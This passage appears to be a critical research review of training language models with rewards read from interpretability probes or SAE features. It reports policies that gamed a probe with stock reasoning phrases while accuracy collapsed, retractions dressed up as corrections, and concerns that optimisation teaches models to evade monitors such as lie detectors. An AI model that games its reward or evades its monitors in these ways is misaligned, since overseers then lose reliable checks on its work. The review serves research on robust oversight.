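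Choosing among 16 answers is also a mild form of optimisation. If the policy writes a particular look-alike once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 16 will contain it about 0.16% of the time, but training can make that look-alike common.

### Two runs on the probe's reading alone

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the whole reward. They ran 100 updates starting from the checker-trained model and, in a separate run, 100 starting from the fine-tuned model. They logged the checker's score in both runs but did not use it in training.

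| Update | Checker-trained start: probe | Checker-trained start: checker | Fine-tuned start: probe | Fine-tuned start: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The checker's average score overstates accuracy because a readable wrong answer still scores 0.1. If every wrong answer was readable, an average score of 0.166 means an accuracy of (0.166 − 0.1)/0.9, or 7.3%. The final policy from the fine-tuned start had exactly this accuracy on new puzzles, down from 29%. The policy from the checker-trained start fell from 55% to 24%. The study's headline loss of 25 points for that run is the drop in the checker's score, while accuracy fell by 31 points.

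Readings can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.99 means that at most 2% of the answers had a reading below 0.5. If we count a reading of 0.5 or more as firing, the probe fired on at least 98% of the answers in both runs. Its precision was therefore about 24% in one run and 7% in the other.

Training with the probe's reading as the reward lowered accuracy to 7%, while training the same fine-tuned model with the checker's score as the reward, using the same settings and number of updates, raised it to 55%. Reinforcement learning itself therefore didn't cause the decline.

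Stopping early would have prevented the damage but gained little. When training began from the checker-trained policy, the highest checker score in the study's table was 0.582, at update 20, only 0.01 above the starting score. When it began from the fine-tuned policy, every later score in the table was below the first.

The KL penalty was too weak to help. With β = 0.001, the formula for the best policy implies that a difference of 0.01 in the probe reading changes the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The logged KL divergence reached 0.37 in the run from the checker-trained model. If that is the total for an answer, the penalty was about 0.0004, compared with a gain of 0.54 in reward. If it is an average per token, the penalty for a 300-token answer would be about 0.11, still much less than the gain.

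The run that started from the fine-tuned model failed faster, which Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute to their having fitted the probe to the checker-trained model's activations. That is plausible, but the fine-tuned model also gave fewer correct answers at the start, so there were fewer to reinforce. With one run per starting point, the difference in timing could also be chance. The two runs and their evaluations cost about $185 in computing, so repeating them would be affordable.

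### Stock phrases and correct answers

To find out what the policy had learned, the team counted seven kinds of stock phrase in its reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and verification phrases such as "this works". They compared 8,000 answers from the checker-trained model with 8,000 from the final policy of the run that started from the fine-tuned model.

| | Checker-trained model | Final probe-rewarded policy |
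|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of kinds of phrase | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Answers with at least three kinds | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong answers with at least three kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between number of kinds and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The final policy's outputs opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and often ended in nonsense. In one case, it was given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, and it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

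Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had learned the style of correct solutions rather than the mathematics. In the probe's training data, right answers tended to contain more of these phrases, so a direction that responds to the phrases would help predict correctness. The policy could raise the probe's reading by writing the phrases, regardless of the equation. They suggest fitting a probe to solutions rewritten in a neutral style but did not try it.

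Their conclusion is stronger than their data support. A correlation of 0.32 means the phrase count explains about a tenth of the variance in correctness. The table also implies that about 17% of the checker-trained model's right answers had at least three kinds of phrase, compared with 12.5% of its wrong ones. Such a weak cue can't account for most of an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must have relied mainly on something else. The phrases may still have been the easiest thing for the policy to change.

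The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of fine-tuning, because the final policy was trained from the fine-tuned model and the table doesn't give that model's phrase count. If that model already used the phrases often, less of the rise from 15% to 100% came from the reward. A more direct test would insert the phrases into the reasoning behind wrong answers and measure whether the probe's reading rises, as Ma and colleagues did with SAE features.

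Another weakness is that the team read the probe at a marker that comes before the equation. A language model's activations at one token depend only on the text up to that token, so the probe could only predict whether the equation would be correct. If the model wrote the same reasoning twice and followed it once with a correct equation and once with a wrong one, both answers would get the same reward. The update also makes every token of a high-scoring output more probable, including a wrong equation at the end. Some of the lost accuracy may come from reading the probe before the equation rather than from the stock phrases, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

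The reading position also casts doubt on the team's account of the run from the checker-trained model. They say this policy exploited the probe by rambling, by which they mean writing one answer after another. But those extra answers come after the marker too, so they can't have raised the reading. According to the study's appendix, generation during training stopped at the first answer, and the repeated answers came from a fault in how the evaluation software detected the end of an output. That policy's reading of 0.99 is therefore still unexplained.

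Even so, it is reasonable to suspect a style confound, because other work has found them in similar settings. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts. Some of its features separated the two groups, but much of the difference was whether the solution looked complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section reached an AUROC of 0.70, though with a large error of ±0.20. A classifier that used all the words reached 0.75 on held-out text. Fitting such a text-only classifier before training takes little compute and shows how much of a feature's accuracy style could explain.

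A model trained on Countdown may also represent correctness and the words used in checking answers in closely related ways. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a different model on the same puzzle and found weights that encode words such as "success", but they did not use those weights as a reward.

### A reader that changed with the policy

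The team replaced the model that computed the reward with a copy of the latest policy every round, so the same text could get a different reward later in a run.

The phrase counts show that the text changed a great deal, but not how much of the rise to 0.99 came from that change. Running the final policy's answers through the original checker-trained model would have isolated the text's contribution.

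Yeung and Ramaswamy call the probe unsafe when the policy has "gradient access" to it. The policy in these runs had no gradient access in the usual sense, because the reward was only a score attached to each finished output. So the failure can occur even when training doesn't directly adjust the weights to raise the probe's reading.

### Whether the direction became causal

Before the probe-only runs, pushing the checker-trained model's activations along the probe's direction did not reliably improve accuracy. The team repeated the test on the final policy from the run that started with this model, again using about 97 partial solutions and a push in a random direction for comparison.

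| Strength of push | Accuracy, random direction | Accuracy, probe direction | Probe minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.253 | +0.041 |
| 1.0 | 0.170 | 0.253 | +0.083 |
| 2.0 | 0.227 | 0.175 | −0.052 |

They focus on the difference of 0.083 and conclude that training had made the direction partly causal. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of that difference is

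√(0.253 × 0.747/97 + 0.170 × 0.830/97) = 0.058

The difference, roughly eight more correct answers out of 97, is therefore 1.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.20. Both pushes used the same partial solutions, so the true standard error could be smaller, but the two sets of results would need a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the difference to be significant.

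The result looks even weaker when compared with accuracy under no push, which was 0.237. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 0.016, and most of the 0.083 difference came from the drop in accuracy under the random push. The team also tried three strengths. If the direction had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance of a difference this high for at least one of them. At the greatest strength, the difference was negative.

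Their main argument is that 0.083 lies outside the range from the earlier test, −0.07 to +0.02. But the ends of that range are the lowest and highest of only three estimates, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At the same strength of push, the difference rose from 0.021 before training to 0.083 after, a change of only 0.7 standard errors.

The team also pushed along another direction that predicts correctness but was not rewarded in training. The result differed from its random control by −0.015, which is 1.2 standard errors below the result for the rewarded direction. Rewarding a direction may well make it causal, especially when the reader changes with the policy, but these data are only suggestive. Detecting an effect of 0.083 80% of the time would take about 380 partial solutions, and the team had 406 puzzles available.

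### Variants that keep the checker in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested two ways to limit the probe's influence, each in one run of 100 updates starting from the fine-tuned model. The first multiplies the probe's reading by the checker's score, so a wrong answer gets a reward of at most 0.1, even with a reading of 1.0. The resulting policy got 61.1% of new puzzles right with its first answer, compared with 58.3% for the model trained on the checker alone.

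That gain of 2.8 points is not statistically significant. The team tested 16 answers to each of 500 puzzles, and answers to the same puzzle are not independent. Using one answer per puzzle, the team reports a p-value of about 0.18. That appears to be one-sided, so the usual two-sided value would be about 0.37. Accuracy did not collapse, which is a more useful finding than the gain.

Multiplication still leaves a small loophole, because a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. A correct answer with a reading of 0.05 earns 0.05, while a wrong one with a reading of 1.0 earns 0.1. Having the checker give wrong answers zero would fix this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, similarly recommends awarding points for reasoning style only when the answer is correct. When its example reward added style points to points for correctness, the total kept rising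 while accuracy fell.

The other variant uses the probe to choose which answers to learn from. The policy writes eight answers to each puzzle, and training uses only the four with the highest probe readings, with rewards still supplied by the checker. Confident wrong answers are likely to be among the four, and their low rewards make the policy less likely to produce them again. Accuracy on the first answer was 59.8%, again not significantly above 58.3%.

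The team reports a clearer effect on style, with the average number of answers per output falling from 1.83 to 0.91. They interpret this as the policy learning to commit early and answer correctly. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of outputs contained no complete answer, and the earlier problem with repeated answers makes the figure hard to interpret.

Their last proposal, which they did not test, uses the probe only as a baseline. In their form of reinforcement learning, the update for an answer depends on how far its reward exceeds a baseline, normally the average reward of the other answers to the same puzzle. They would replace that average with the other answers' average probe reading. For *G* answers with checker scores *r* and probe readings *v*, the amount of credit for answer *i* is

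*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (1/(*G* − 1)) Σ *vⱼ*, summed over all *j* other than *i*

The baseline *b* for an answer doesn't depend on that answer, so its average contribution to the update is

*b* Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = *b* ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = *b* ∇1 = 0

Raising the reading therefore does not benefit the policy. It is less clear whether the method helps. At the start of the run from the checker-trained model, the average reading was 0.45 and the average checker score was 0.57, so a typical answer would get extra credit of 0.12. This extra credit cancels out on average but adds noise, and the usual baseline is already at the right level.

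*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) tested a related design on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probe detects "reasoning theater", the steps a model writes after it could already give the right answer. An answer gets the checker's score if the probe's average reading is below a threshold, and zero otherwise. On programming problems, the share of answers the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. An AI judge with no access to the probe rated 73% of the answers as free of reasoning theater, up from 49%. On new answers labelled without the probe, its AUROC was still 1.000, so in this case the probe still detected reasoning theater after training. Unlike in the Countdown runs, the checker stayed in the reward and the probe read a copy of the model that was actually frozen.

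The effect on accuracy is uncertain. With one answer per problem, the final policy solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training. The gap is about four problems, which chance could easily explain. The main results table instead gives the best score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%.

In SAEPO, the credit-sharing method of Zhao and colleagues, SAE features have no fixed link to correctness. If *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the average similarity of a token's features to those in correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the token's extra credit is based on

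ρ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

where ρ is 1 when right and wrong answers are equally common and shrinks as they become unbalanced. The checker decides which answers count as correct, and the calculation starts again with every new batch. If stock phrases became as common in wrong answers as in right ones, *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ would become equal for those phrases, and the extra credit would disappear. The Countdown probe had no such correction, because its weights stayed the same while the policy's answers changed.

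Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the less influence the probe has on the update, the better the outcome. A simpler explanation fits their results equally well, which is that training worked only when the reward included the checker. The difference matters because they recommend their three safer designs for tasks that have no checker, such as open-ended writing, but all three designs need one. Without a checker, their results support using the probe only to choose among finished answers, and they tested that on puzzles whose answers they could check.

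### A robot guided by SAE features

No published study appears to have trained a policy with an SAE feature as its only reward. The closest experiment comes from robotics and involves no training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* examines Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot in simulation. The experimenters built a reward from SAE features that seemed to be associated with success. At each stage, they generated several sequences of movements, and the robot carried out the one with the highest reward.

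| Method of choosing movements | Successes in four episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal method | 4 |
| The experimenters' own sampler, without the reward | 3 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 |
| Random sequence | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |

The chosen movements had much higher SAE rewards than random ones, but they didn't succeed more often. This looks like the Countdown result, in which the score rose but the outcome it was supposed to predict didn't improve.

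Four episodes are far too few to establish that. With one success in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to 81%. If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as the one between this result and the sampler's three successes would still arise by chance about half the time. Octo's normal method also succeeded in all four episodes, so no reward could have improved on it. Since choosing at random did just as badly, the features may have been uninformative about which movements to choose, rather than misleading. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for SAE features associated with success and failure in robots, used 500 runs.

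## Rewards read from a frozen copy of the model

In the Countdown runs, Yeung and Ramaswamy rewarded only a probe's reading, taken from a model that changed with the policy, and accuracy collapsed. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire took the readings from a frozen copy of the model. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google, to withdraw or correct its own hallucinations (false claims presented as fact). The policy mostly learned what the probes' labels describe, and the probes still worked on the trained model. The "features" in the title are probes fitted to labelled examples, not labelled SAE features.

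### Four probes

To get labelled examples, the team gave Gemma about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography, and asked for as many specific details as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice by web search. It found support for 65% of them and judged 23% to be false. The rest were undecided, often because the two checks disagreed.

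Gemma then reviewed each false claim and kept, retracted or corrected it. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The team fitted four probes to these data:

1. The localisation probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination. Its AUROC on held-out claims was 0.94.
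3. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
4. The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws it.

The first two monitor the policy's answers, and the last two supply the reward. The localisation probe is a small transformer. The others are attention probes, which read every token in a passage instead of only one. For each token *t*, an attention probe computes two vectors from the activations, a key *kₜ* and a value *vₜ*. It compares the key with a learned query *q* and combines the values:

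αₜ = exp(*q·kₜ*/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q·kₛ*/√*d*), summed over all tokens *s*

output = Σ αₜ*vₜ*

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. Tokens whose keys match the query get more weight, and a final layer turns the output into probabilities. Each probe does this with several queries at once.

### The reward

In each round of training, the policy writes answers and the frozen copy of Gemma reads them. The monitoring probes flag claims with a hallucination probability of at least 0.7. For each flagged claim, the system collects 32 interventions, and the frozen copy reads those too. Training then favours the interventions that receive a higher reward than the average for the same claim.

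The probe's reading is only part of the reward. The original Gemma also judges each intervention by reading its text, and the team combines the two as follows:

| Intervention | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or refers to the fact-checking set-up | 0 |
| Does something other than the action it declares | 0 |
| Specific correction | Correction probe's reading, limited to 0.1–0.95 |
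| Less specific correction | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (retraction probe's reading − λ), with the bracket limited to 0.1–0.95 |

λ keeps the policy from only retracting, which is easier than correcting. It starts at 0 and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the valid interventions. When λ is 0.3, a retraction with a reading of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.39, while a specific correction with the same reading earns 0.9.

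### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 new questions. The appendix lists hallucinations per answer for three random seeds, and their averages show where the fall comes from:

| | Hallucinations per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, without interventions | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, with interventions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
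| The same, after subtracting the errors that the interventions resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The first 10 points come from the policy making fewer false claims even without interventions, while its answers contain about as many checkable claims as before training (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6). Another 35 points come from the effect of inserted interventions on the rest of the answer, since a policy that has just withdrawn a false claim is less likely to build on it. The last 13 points are the errors that the interventions themselves fix or retract, minus the true claims they wrongly reject.

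Much of the reduction in hallucinations doesn't depend on the reward. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring probes and inserted interventions, had 31% fewer hallucinations. Training raised the reduction to 57%, and choosing the best of 32 interventions added another point or so. In one run, the team fine-tuned Gemma on the graded examples instead of using reinforcement learning, and the reduction was 39%.

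The reward most clearly affected the interventions. Of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, the original model fixed 4% and correctly retracted 13%, while the trained policy fixed 16.5% and retracted 36%. Gemini graded these outcomes, not the probes, so real success rose along with the reward, at least by Gemini's standard. General ability barely changed. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less.

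Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 updates would have cost $344,064. Computing the probe rewards cost $3,818, about 90 times less, but this excludes the cost of labelling data for the probes. At the same price of $35 per 1,000 requests, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 interventions would cost roughly $58,000. With labelling included, the probes are roughly five or six times cheaper for a single run, though a developer could reuse them in later runs.

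### The monitoring probes before and after training

The monitoring probes are a test of how well an old probe survives training that doesn't reward it. The team reports their precision and recall on the trained policy's own activations. The counts in the appendix allow the same calculation for the original model, treating each caught hallucination as one correct flag:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
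|---|---|---|
| Precision, interventions not inserted | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Recall, interventions not inserted | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Precision, interventions inserted | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Recall, interventions inserted | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Without inserted interventions, the probes worked almost as well after training as before. Their precision dropped slightly, seemingly because the policy hallucinated less. They wrongly flagged about 2.6% of non-hallucinated claims both before and after training, so with fewer hallucinations to catch, false alarms made up a larger share of the flags.

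With inserted interventions, the probes missed more hallucinations after training, but they also raised fewer false alarms (1.9% of other claims, down from 2.5%). This suggests that their readings fell relative to the fixed threshold of 0.7, not that they became worse at telling true from false. If the readings for hallucinations and for other claims follow normal curves of equal width, the figures imply an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.95 in all four cases. Alternatively, the hallucinations left after several interventions may be harder to detect.

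### Swapping the activations behind the reward

The reward probes face a harder test, because the policy had a reason to exploit them. Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 interventions for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. They did this once with the probes reading the trained policy and once with them reading the original model. The main text describes a comparison on one seed, but the appendix lists three, with these averages:

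| Trained policy's interventions | Fixed | Correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choosing | 16.5% | 35.7% |
| Best of 32, trained policy's activations | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| Best of 32, original model's activations | 22.7% | 32.7% |

It made almost no difference whether the probes read activations from the trained policy or from a frozen copy of the original model. A developer can therefore run the probes on the trained policy without keeping the original in memory. The team concludes that the probes' ordering of interventions doesn't depend on which model the activations come from.

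That conclusion is slightly broader than the test supports. The system first takes a majority vote among the 32 interventions on whether to correct or retract, and the probe only picks the best one within the winning group. The test therefore covers only the top choice, and the rest of the ranking could change without affecting the result.

The test could also miss a partial decline in the probe's usefulness. Choosing among 32 raised the trained policy's total success rate only from 52.2% to 55.3%. A useless probe would presumably have given about 52%, so the test does rule that out. But if the probe had lost a fifth of its value for choosing, the total would have dropped by only about 0.6 points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. The same procedure raised the total from 17% to 31% on the original model's interventions, so having the trained model read those texts would have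 been a more sensitive test.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire study, defines five levels of monitoring according to how much of the original probe has to change. The strictest level reuses the same probe at the same layer of the trained model, as the swap does. This is the old-direction test applied to an attention probe instead of a single direction.

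### Ranking and calibration

If training raises all of a probe's readings by the same amount, their order stays the same, but the probe loses its calibration (the match between a reading and the actual probability), and an alarm set at a fixed threshold becomes unreliable.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a large shift of this kind after reinforcement learning that didn't reward the probe's score. The probe distinguishes problems whose answer can be derived from those whose answer can't, and a score above zero means "derivable". In ten trained models, average scores were between +22 and +27 for derivable problems and between +2 and +13 for underivable ones, so the probe now misclassified the typical underivable problem. The AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so a new cutoff would have restored most of the probe's accuracy.

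The swap test in *Features as Rewards* can't detect such a shift in the reward probes, because it uses only their ranking. During training, the frozen copy prevented the problem. A developer who later moves the probes to the trained policy should check the threshold again on newly labelled answers, even if the ranking still looks good.

### Why the policy didn't learn to fool the probes

Some critics warn, for example in the post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually ruins it. Prasad and colleagues reply that in their set-up "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". But the reward is read from a frozen copy of the model, so the policy can raise it only by changing the text it writes. Their experiment therefore compares two kinds of text, good interventions and text that fools the probes.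 They describe the result more accurately in the paper's discussion, where they say that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe.

Freezing the reader may have had other benefits. When Fel and colleagues trained a model to give fewer harmful answers, rewards from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness more than continually updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and left the trained policy easier to monitor. However, the frozen reader used a simple difference between average activations, so the type of detector may explain part of the advantage.

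A frozen reader doesn't remove look-alikes, and neither the KL penalty nor a short run explains why they didn't dominate here. Under the best policy for a penalty strength of 0.02, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 150. After 192 updates, the team also replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy, so from then on the penalty no longer tied the policy to the original model. The run had only 360 updates, but each used 32,768 interventions, for a total of nearly 12 million.

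The other parts of the reward are a more likely explanation. Gibberish lost points, and vague text earned nothing, however high its probe reading. To earn a high reward, text that fooled the probes therefore also had to be a readable, specific intervention of about the usual length, and such text is often a good intervention anyway.

The probes may also have been unusually hard to fool. The team fitted the correction probe to about 489,000 graded examples and the retraction probe to about 138,000. Both read the whole intervention, while the Countdown probe read one token before the answer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that its early probes, which averaged over all tokens or read only the last one, became easy to evade as answers grew longer during training. Adding an attention step made the score robust to length.

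The activations also contained information that Gemma could not state when prompted. When the probes chose among 256 interventions by the original model, their choice succeeded 34% of the time. When Gemma graded the same interventions in writing, its choice succeeded 22% of the time. A single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a policy on Gemma's written grades, and the policy hallucinated more.

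A good retraction is easy to write, so retracting was the easiest way to earn the reward, and it happened to be something the team wanted. After 60 updates, the policy correctly retracted 50% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, up from 13%, while the share it corrected fell from 4% to under 3%. As λ rose, the policy shifted towards corrections.

### Where the label fits less well

The same habit did harm when the monitor flagged a true claim by mistake. The original model stood by such claims 37% of the time, but this fell to 5% after 60 updates and essentially zero by the end. Only corrections and retractions could earn a positive reward, so training gave the policy no incentive to defend a true claim. The reward probes couldn't correct this, because the team had fitted them only to interventions on false claims. A sentence such as "I'm not familiar with that study" reads the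 same whether or not the study exists.

"Good retraction" therefore still fairly described what the policy was rewarded for on false claims, but not on true ones. The damage was limited because the monitor wrongly flagged only about one claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts each true claim that the policy rejects as a new error. Some answers still went badly wrong. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a false detail, later claimed not to know the case at all, and then spent the rest of the answer making statements and withdrawing them. About 3% of answers with inserted interventions failed in a similar way.

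Some of the corrections may also be closer to retractions. The appendix prints 20 randomly chosen interventions by the trained policy, of which 12 are corrections. Ten of those deny that the thing in question exists or happened, and most then offer something more general. In one, the policy withdraws an invented 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." and adds that the link is understood "through numerous studies". Gemini graded this as fixed, but a stricter reader might call it a retraction with a vague claim added. A correction can earn a reward of up to 0.95 and a retraction at most 0.62, so the policy had an incentive to present retractions as corrections. The team's stricter test of specificity was meant to prevent this. The list contains no corrections by the original model, so it can't show whether training made the pattern more common.

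The main evaluation can't settle this either, because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini accepts padded retractions as corrections, the probes learn to reward them, the policy learns to write them, and the evaluation counts them as successes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels are consistent "by construction". They checked more than 500 examples by hand, but their description of these checks gives no agreement rate.

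Success rates also don't fully settle the firing test, because they don't show what share of highly scored interventions succeed. Suppose the reward probes gave a high reading to 90% of the trained policy's interventions on real hallucinations. Since 52% of all those interventions succeeded, at most 58% of the highly scored ones could have. The team shows one failed correction with a reading of 0.785, so confident errors do occur. People could measure how common they are by grading highly scored interventions from the original and trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

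That comparison would be most useful after a longer run. The share of hallucinations that the policy fixed was still rising when training stopped, so a later decline like the one Gao and colleagues found would not have shown up. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might teach the policy to evade the probes, and call their result "only a first data point".

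## Probe scores as preference labels and penalties

Prasad and colleagues rewarded outputs that a probe scored highly. A developer who wants less of something, such as toxic replies or cheating, can instead use the probe's scores to label which of two answers the policy should prefer, or subtract the score from another reward. Most of the experiments below use the score only as an external signal, but one method also passes gradients through the probe.

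### An early penalty for sycophancy

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) put a probe inside a reward model to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They subtracted the probe's score from the original reward. Bhalla and colleagues later tested the same kind of correction.

If trained only on questions of opinion, the probe would have learned to classify any agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the Earth is round. The training examples therefore also included questions with a right answer, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

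To test the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman had a chat model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. With the original reward, choosing from more comments made the chosen one depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, but with the penalty it depended less. GPT-4 judged how positive the comments were, so this measurement didn't rely on the probe. But they didn't train a policy, and neither the chat model nor the reward model changed, so the experiment didn't test the probe on activations changed by training with the penalty.

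### Toxicity probes as preference labels

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, to try to make its replies to toxic online comments less toxic. Each of their probes is a logistic regression on layer 20, averaged over the tokens of a reply. They fitted each probe to 500 replies that a separate text classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic.

They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model:

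1. The original model writes five replies to each of 10,000 comments.
2. The probe scores the replies. The one with the lowest toxicity score becomes the preferred reply, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected reply.
3. Training makes the preferred replies more probable relative to the rejected ones.

A second run used the average of ten probes, and a third used the text classifier instead of a probe. After training, the team tested three kinds of probe on the model's activations: those used in training, old probes kept out of training, and new ones fitted to the trained model. The lower half of the table covers a different method, described later.

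| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, other old probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
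| The same, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

All three DPO runs reduced the share of toxic replies from the original model's 23%. The probe used to label the pairs still ranked toxic replies above others almost perfectly. Surprisingly, probes did worse on the model trained with the text classifier, even though its training involved no probe.

### Did the probes' labels preserve the signal?

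Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO gives the policy a reason to keep whatever the probe detects, because the policy has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. The text classifier's labels would give it no such reason. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the DPO loss counts against it. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, the loss is

−log *S*(β log[*p*(*y*⁺)/*q*(*y*⁺)] − β log[*p*(*y*⁻)/*q*(*y*⁻)])

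Here *S* is the logistic function, *p* is the policy's probability and *q* is the original model's. The loss depends only on how probable the two texts are. The team also sampled and scored every reply on the original model before training began, so the probe could influence the policy only through its choice of pairs. The classifier chose pairs in the same way. Because the team had fitted the probes to the classifier's labels, both sets of pairs should mostly contrast more toxic text with less toxic text. With either set, the policy needs to represent toxicity to tell the texts apart.

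The figure of 0.770 probably also overstates the damage. An old probe reached 0.866 on the same model, and a new linear probe could have found the same direction, so toxicity must still have been at least that detectable. The new probes may have done worse because they had fewer toxic replies to learn from. If each used 500 replies, as the old ones did, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with 115 before training.

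Chance could explain much of the rest. Each condition was run once, and Wehner and Fritz don't report how many replies each AUROC is based on. If they used the same 100 replies as for measuring toxicity, only 11 in the classifier run were toxic. The standard error would then be about 0.09 for the AUROC of 0.770 and 0.05 for the AUROC of 0.926, so the two would be 1.6 standard errors apart.

The labels may also be a problem. The same text classifier chose the pairs in one run and labeled replies as toxic or not in every run. Training against a classifier tends to leave replies that are borderline or misclassified, and probe scores will match the classifier's labels less often on those. But by the same reasoning, training on pairs chosen by the probe should have lowered the probe's own AUROC, which stayed at 0.977, so this effect may also be small.

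A better test would run the same human-labelled texts through all three trained models. If the probes did equally well on each, the original difference would have come from the replies the models wrote, not from changes DPO made to their activations.

### Passing gradients through the probe

In their other method, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability to the training loss:

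loss = prediction loss + λ × probe's reading

As in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, training adjusted the model's weights to lower a frozen probe's score. The comments were also fixed, so the model couldn't lower the score by writing something else. The penalty therefore acted only on how the model represented toxic text.

The penalty had little effect on behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced that to 35%. Strengthening the penalty didn't help much either. In a separate comparison with ten probes used in turn, toxicity was 37% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 1,000. We would expect this if the model mostly learned to represent toxic text differently without writing less of it, although the team doesn't report the probe's readings at those settings.

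The AUROC of the single training probe was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, so the old direction had become slightly less accurate. Toxicity was still as easy to detect as before, since a newly fitted probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic replies alike and mostly preserved their order. That would explain why the AUROC fell only slightly, but an alarm based on the old probe would need a lower threshold.

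The paper concludes that DPO preserves probes better than a penalty in the loss does. The two experiments don't show this, because they also differ in other ways, including the text the model trained on and whether training reduced toxicity at all.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Toxicity is easy to see in the text. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where the people labelling answers can't see the problem. Their 65,000 examples each contain some background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a lie. The probe reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of an answer. If it flags the answer, an expert checks it. Simulated preferences then follow these values:

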